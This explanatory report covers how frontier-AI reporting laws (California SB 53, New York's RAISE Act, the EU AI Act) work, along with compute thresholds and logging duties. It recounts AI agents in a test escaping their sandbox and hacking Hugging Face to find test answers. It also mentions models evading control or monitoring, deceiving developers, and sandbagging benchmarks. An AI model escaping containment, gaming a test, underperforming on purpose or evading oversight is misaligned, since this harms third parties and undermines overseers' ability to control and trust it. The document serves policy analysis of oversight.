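# Technical methods that let regulators see into AI systems, and how they complement mandatory reporting

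## What developers must report, and what reports leave out

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to give a regulator or the public specified information, on a schedule or after certain events. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such duties for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies must describe how they manage severe risks, publish facts about each model they release, and notify the authorities of certain serious incidents. Almost all of this information comes from the developer. Technical methods such as automatic logs, measurements of computing power, independent testing and cryptographic proofs can help a developer write an accurate report and help an outsider check it. These methods are all meant to provide visibility, which is what an outsider can learn and check about how a company builds and uses an AI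 system and how that system behaves.

A regulator can use a released model as any customer can and read what the developer publishes. From outside, it cannot directly see how much computing went into training, what the developer's own tests found, or what a model did recently on the developer's internal network. Some of the most important facts concern models that no customer has used yet. The developer holds all of this information and also decides what to measure, at a time when a bad result could delay a product.

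### Four duties in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a useful example because it contains four kinds of reporting duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The provisions below follow the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

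A company's reporting duties depend on its training compute and its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the developer can count those operations directly. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million.

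The most general duty is to publish a safety framework. A large frontier developer must explain on its website how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it identifies and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days with a justification, and follow the framework. The company decides how demanding the framework should be. The Assembly committee noted in a later analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

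Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, even if its staff rely on it heavily.

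Under a third duty, large developers must confidentially send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The developer designs and carries out the assessment itself and has to share only a summary.

All frontier developers, not only large ones, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days run from discovery, no report is due for an incident that nobody at the company notices. The framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents, but the act doesn't prescribe a method or a minimum level of monitoring.

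Both kinds of confidential report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Both kinds are exempt from California's public records law, although the office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The public can therefore see the frameworks and release reports, but will see only aggregated information about incidents.

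Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, by a civil action for up to $1 million per violation. A violation can be a missing document, an unreported incident, a breach of the company's own framework, or a materially false or misleading statement, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

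### Which incidents count

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

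Four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury. The third is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, if this results in death or bodily injury. Copying a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone would therefore fall outside this category. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

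An incident in July 2026 showed how much this leaves out. According to a paper by the Assembly committee, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test found an unknown flaw in the link between their isolated environment and the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) on the news site Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the definition's four categories did not apply, and that the fourth, deception, might fit in part, though it considered this doubtful.

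The public learned of the attack anyway. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, and OpenAI made its own disclosure some days later, according to KQED. This depended on the victim being able to detect the break-in and willing to talk about it. OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. California's Attorney General sued the company over the attack for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

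Other omissions concern subject matter. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination, and that the law does not cover systems that governments use to score people or flag them for fraud. Better measurement would not change these omissions, because they are choices about what the law is for. The act does list the kind of conduct in the Hugging Face case, an autonomous cyberattack, but the case was excluded because of the amount of harm.

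### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a more demanding bill and ended up close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so events too small to meet California's definition don't meet New York's either.

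The differences are in procedure and administration. New York gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The period begins when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for internal debate about whether it has. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule needs the agreement of the new state office that receives them. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact persons, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office.

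The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The act's general definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and serious harm to property or the environment, a far lower threshold than 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, powers with no counterpart in SB 53.

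| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ floating-point operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
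| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | No separate periodic summary |
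| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Trust but verify

The case for a law of this type goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led. It based its principles on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop the argument for SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that rules made too early may entrench practices that do not work, while waiting for more evidence may leave the public exposed. Because companies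 have most of the expertise, they argue, the state should let companies design their own risk management, require them to disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to verify their claims. Cuéllar worked on both reports, so the second is partly a defence of the approach by one of its designers.

Critics reply that the statute provides trust but very little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, says the law offers no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's suspicions. The brief adds that a company could lawfully publish a framework committing it to almost nothing, and could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. Its criticism has support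 in the California Report, which called transparency alone insufficient and independent verification necessary, and cited the tobacco industry as a case of companies distorting what the public understood.

The critics are right about what the statute contains. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's systems or demand the records behind a report. A developer must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it would still comply if it reported that they were not involved at all. The whistleblower provisions come closest to an independent channel. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when those employees report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

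One part of the criticism is out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation held up New York's RAISE Act as the stronger example because the version then awaiting signature required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The March 2026 amendment repealed that version.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later rules. They say California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Their view has some support, since later rules have come quickly. Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. California has since created a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS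 News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

But the argument depends on the reports containing the evidence that later lawmakers will need. The first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, and the state's reporting rules did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, which prompted OpenAI's own call for amendments. If the thresholds exclude everything short of a catastrophe, SB 53 will produce plenty of evidence about companies' stated policies but little about what their models do.

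### What a technical method can add

Technical methods can complement reporting by producing the facts that go into reports. A company has to detect an incident before it can report it, and a company that runs thousands of agents at once will probably rely on monitoring software to do so. Similarly, a developer has to meter or estimate its training compute before it can know whether the law applies to it. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53's definitions, the act requires it to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

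Other methods check a report that already exists. Suppose a company states in its release report that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. A government laboratory with access to the model can run its own tests and compare the results. An auditor can compare the company's published framework with its internal records, and a cryptographic proof can in principle confirm that a particular computation took place as described. All of these methods need a claim to check, and there may be none if the company had no duty to make a statement or left out the awkward part.

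Technical methods can also reveal what no report covers. Outside investigators who read the records of an agent's actions may find conduct that falls below every legal threshold, and power or network measurements at a data centre might expose a large training run that nobody declared. This kind of visibility is the hardest to obtain, because investigators often need access that the developer has no obligation to grant. If outsiders can read the log a company keeps to fill in its incident form, they can also use it to check the form.

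How much any such evidence is worth depends on five questions, and a California incident report shows why each of them matters.

An accurate report can still mislead by leaving things out. California's incident form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved, but the underlying logs stay with the company.

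Someone could edit or delete a record after an event and before an official reads it. When developers redact a published document, SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it sets no such rule for the raw records behind an incident report.

Even an intact log may not be independent of the developer, because it may come from software that the developer configured and so contain only what the developer chose to record. Members of the public can also file incident reports in California, but they will rarely know what happened inside a company's test environment.

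Reports may not be timely. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours during the July attack, KQED reported. A report due within 15 days can help people learn from an attack that fast but is of little use for stopping it, and a quarterly summary may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

Detailed evidence about a frontier model can expose trade secrets, users' data or security holes. SB 53 therefore restricts who may read the confidential reports. This protects the company and perhaps public safety, but it also keeps the reports from independent researchers who might have spotted an error.

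## Declaring training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers calculate this figure themselves. Within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, they must notify the European Commission and supply the evidence.

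A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Providers of smaller models don't have to notify the Commission, but their technical documentation must still state training compute, training time and energy use.

Developers have no standard method for calculating total training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods and ways for a regulator to check the results. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's views.

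### Two ways to calculate the total

In the hardware method, the provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved in practice. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Peak speed depends on the number format. A chip typically does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

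The other method estimates compute from the number of model parameters and training tokens. Processing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the provider counts only those.

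Suppose a provider trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware method gives:

20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has 200 billion active parameters and the provider trains it on 50 trillion tokens, so the second method gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

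Either way, the total is about six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the provider must notify. At this pace, the run would pass that threshold on its fifteenth day. The total is still below the 10²⁶ operations at which the California and New York laws apply.

The hardware result depends on the utilisation and peak chip speed used to calculate it. With the same chips and the same 90 days, 20% utilisation would give 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 60% would give 9.2 × 10²⁵. A provider that trained with 16-bit numbers but mistakenly used the chip's 8-bit peak speed would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the American laws covered the model.

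### Why the study prefers the hardware method

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by no more than a factor of two. The short formula gives results close to those of more detailed calculations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

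A factor of 1.4 hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but it can determine whether the provider of a model close to it has to notify. For example, one method might give 0.9 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵. The study proposes requiring providers to report both figures and applying the threshold to their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here that is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, so the provider would have to notify.

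The paper nonetheless recommends the hardware method as the main one. It is simple, lets developers keep the size of their models and datasets secret, and works for any training technique. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A count based on chips and hours would include all of this computing, whereas a formula that covered only the learning step would miss more than 99% of it.

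The hardware method has limits too. It cannot separate the operations that different techniques used, especially when two programs share a chip. It also does not cover work done on someone else's machines, such as generating the outputs that a developer buys from another company's model and trains on.

For a hardware estimate, Erben and colleagues say a regulator should ask for utilisation logs covering the whole run and the chips' specifications in the number format used. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so they would accept averages for the cluster instead of a log from every chip. For a model-based estimate, they say the provider should supply the active parameters and token counts for each phase of training, details of the architecture and text lengths, and ideally the formula it applied to each phase. Cluster averages are easier to file, but the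 provider computes them, so a regulator that accepts them still needs the provider to keep the underlying logs in case of a dispute.

### What goes into the total

A recital in the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, says the training compute total covers activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". This wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and any that creates training material tailored to the model's current state, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They would exclude abandoned experiments. They would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

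The 20% allowance is generous for models near the threshold. A provider with a true total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ could omit 15% of it and declare 0.94 × 10²⁵. The hardware estimate, which normally includes all the compute, is meant to expose omissions like this.

The study proposes excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model, because developers can reuse the data for other models and auditors would struggle to tell which model produced which data. But the same recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as the study acknowledges, so a provider that followed this proposal could declare too little compute.

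### When a provider "knows"

The two-week notification period can start before training does, once a provider knows that its model will exceed the compute threshold. The provider becomes more certain of this as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, when it is planning its infrastructure, it has only a rough idea of the model's size. One to three months before, it has a design and an approximate amount of data. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make the compute estimate more reliable. The provider usually fixes the configuration and commits the chips between a few days and two weeks before training.

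Erben and colleagues treat this last commitment as the moment of knowledge, because by then the developer can estimate confidently but has not yet used most of the compute. They are less consistent about when it happens, elsewhere putting it at one to three weeks or three to four weeks before training. The difference affects what the Commission can do, because a provider that commits its chips four weeks ahead must notify before training begins, while one that commits three days ahead could wait until the eleventh day of training, when the run in the example above would already be three-quarters of the way to 10²⁵.

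The first notice should list the chips assigned to each training phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate. It can contain little about risk because the model isn't trained yet. The proposal therefore includes a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final.

All of this assumes that a training run has a clear beginning. Some developers may start updating a model continuously. The study suggests that their duty should arise when they commit to a plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period. When one company continues training another's model, the duty would arise once the combined training compute is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

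### Checking a declared total

Suppose the provider in the example wanted to avoid the EU's heavier duties and declared 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it admitted to using 20,000 chips for 90 days, it would have to claim utilisation of about 6%, far below the normal range. It could instead claim to have trained for only 13 days, but then it would also have to lower the token count in the model-based estimate from 50 trillion to 7.5 trillion and report energy figures that match the shorter run. The main benefit of asking for two estimates is that a provider has to falsify several inputs to declare a false total.

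Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's figures with one another cannot detect fraud, because every figure comes from the provider, and a careful provider could make them all agree. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, which makes a moderate discrepancy hard to interpret. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch a gross inconsistency, but a provider slightly above the threshold could understate its total by a third with little risk of detection.

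The study identifies cloud companies as a source of independent evidence, since they rent out much of the hardware used for training and already collect data on customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for three months, it probably conducted a large training run, and the cloud company could calculate an upper limit on the run's size. But a developer can split its work between several cloud companies, and some developers own the data centres they use or have close ties to the owner. It is also unclear whether the regulator has the legal authority to demand the data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study suggests a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the declared figures.

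Regulators could also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. Larger training runs have tended to produce better models in a fairly predictable way, so a model that scores far above what its declared compute would suggest might deserve investigation. Employees can report false declarations under the EU's whistleblower rules, which the AI Act applies to breaches of its own provisions. Finding undeclared training runs is harder and depends more on monitoring chips and data centres.

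### What an accurate total misses

An accurate total may still be a poor guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute. More pretraining reliably made models more capable. Writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter describe how this relationship has weakened. (Two authors of the Joint Research Centre study gave them feedback, so the two pieces are not wholly independent.)

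The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a pretrained model for good answers. This can teach the model to reason through hard problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, as OpenAI did not publish the figure. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards total training compute. However, they count each operation equally, although an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than one spent on further pretraining.

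Developers also had practical reasons to limit pretraining. According to estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and occupied roughly half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving customers.

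In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Rules that count only the student's training miss most of the compute behind its abilities. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to run the teacher to produce training signals, but not the compute used to train the teacher. This is workable because a developer may use one teacher for many students, but it means that a distilled model can be far more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

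Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Kimi K2 was trained partly on practice tasks, tools and marking schemes that other models had written. Counting the operations used to produce such material is difficult, and the total would be a poor measure of its quality.

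Training totals exclude the computing that a model uses after release. Many models do better when they can spend longer on a problem, try several answers, or use tools such as web search and a coding environment. Erben and colleagues consider these techniques outside the scope of a threshold for model developers, since whoever deploys the model often chooses whether to use them. They would count such techniques when developers use them during training. The exclusion is reasonable for deciding who must notify, but a chatbot and a much more capable agent built on the same model can have the same declared total.

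### Claude models below 10²⁶

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the California and New York laws appeared earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more operations than that. It also required them to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, about five times the peak of the cluster in the example. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

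On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. This is evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold is now too high to cover many leading models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added the same day that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

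This has serious consequences for California's SB 53, under which officials cannot designate a model below the compute threshold as a frontier model. If Anthropic counted operations as the act does, most of its 2026 models are not legally frontier models. At least one may still be above the threshold, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer that must publish a safety framework. But the act's other three duties, on release reports, internal use and critical incidents, would not apply to the models below the threshold, however capable they are. New York's law has the same gap.

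The EU is better placed because its threshold is 10²⁵, so a model below 10²⁶ may still exceed it. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. Yet Erben and colleagues advised the EU in 2025 to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. They feared that the lower threshold would overwhelm the regulator with older, less dangerous models, although their forecasts of how many models would exceed it by August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. If the EU had taken the advice, it would have lost the automatic presumption of systemic risk for most of the year's Claude models.

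The disclosure also weakens the case for checking declared training compute against a model's performance, because a developer with unusually efficient methods would look like one that was hiding compute. Outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude were too high for much the same reason, and only Anthropic had the data to correct them.

Anthropic called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. That is at most part of the explanation, because the attack also fell outside most of California's definition of a critical safety incident.

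David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had warned that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which uses the same threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's figures cast doubt on the hundredfold gap, since most of its recent models were less than ten times above 10²⁵, if they were above it at all. His concern about smaller companies is stronger, because training gets cheaper every year and a fixed threshold will reach more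 of them unless the law also has a revenue test, as California's does for its heavier duties.

### A first filter, and what could replace it

Epoch AI suggests using compute thresholds to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, which regulators can then assess with better evidence. Defenders of the thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger. Compute is useful for this initial selection because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, auditors can examine the records afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute. Because large training runs are expensive, a threshold also spares most small developers without anyone having to test their models.

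Measuring capability directly would avoid many of the problems above, but it can only be done after training. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) also vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. Erben and colleagues think a varied set of benchmarks would reduce these problems, and that regulators could use them alongside compute. They are less keen on a threshold based on training cost. They cite an estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, but computing gets cheaper each year, and companies could argue about whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

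In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but noted that loss does not reflect anything done after pretraining. Loss also depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

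Kaplan made a similar objection and supported it with data. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave to raise its score.

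Kaplan would instead combine benchmark scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and audits by outsiders working inside the company. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. Most of these measures require far more access than a compute declaration, so they would be hard to apply to every model. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers have to provide that access.

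California may also start asking developers for a different compute figure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts appointed by Governor Newsom recommended in November that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would measure a company's activity over time and could rise sharply even if no single training run crossed a legal threshold.

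## Automatic logs in high-risk AI systems

Investigators need logs to find out what an AI system did to a particular person on a particular day. A log is a record of events that the system writes automatically as they happen. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI.

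The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

### What the system must record

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer watch how the system is working.

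Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article also does not require protecting entries against later editing.

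*Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers from aai-institute, recommends logging each use of the model and giving each dataset version and training run a unique identifier, so that someone can later reconstruct how the provider made the model. An investigator could then trace a bad decision back to the data behind it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this kind of logging is not enough when people and AI systems work together. Current logs usually record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from human reviewers who approve everything without reading it, and these logs can miss both problems even when they show that the software worked perfectly.

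A technical standard could settle much of this. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. In July 2026, EU lawmakers still described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed, and gave the delay as a reason for postponing the rules.

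### How long companies keep logs, and who can demand them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Who controls a log depends on how the provider delivers the product. The vendor of the screening tool probably holds most of the entries if the tool runs on its servers, but may hold none if the employer runs it on its own machines.

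National authorities can demand access to a provider's logs with a reasoned request. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request access through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that oversees products on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, requires that authority to obtain the records from the provider or deployer where necessary and hand them over in machine-readable form.

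The same regulation gives the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and order a company to retain any data the office needs to assess compliance. Retention orders could be especially important because they can stop a company from deleting logs when the six months are up, but the office has to know about a problem before it can issue one.

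The act gives people affected by a decision much less access. A rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision and request their personal data under data protection law. Neither right lets the applicant inspect the full log, which also contains other applicants' data.

### When the duties apply

The logging and retention duties were due to apply to Annex III systems, which include hiring tools, from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

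The postponement does not cover the chapter of the act containing Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of technology rules, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. Formally, providers must therefore start reporting serious incidents well over a year before they must start keeping the logs that would explain them.

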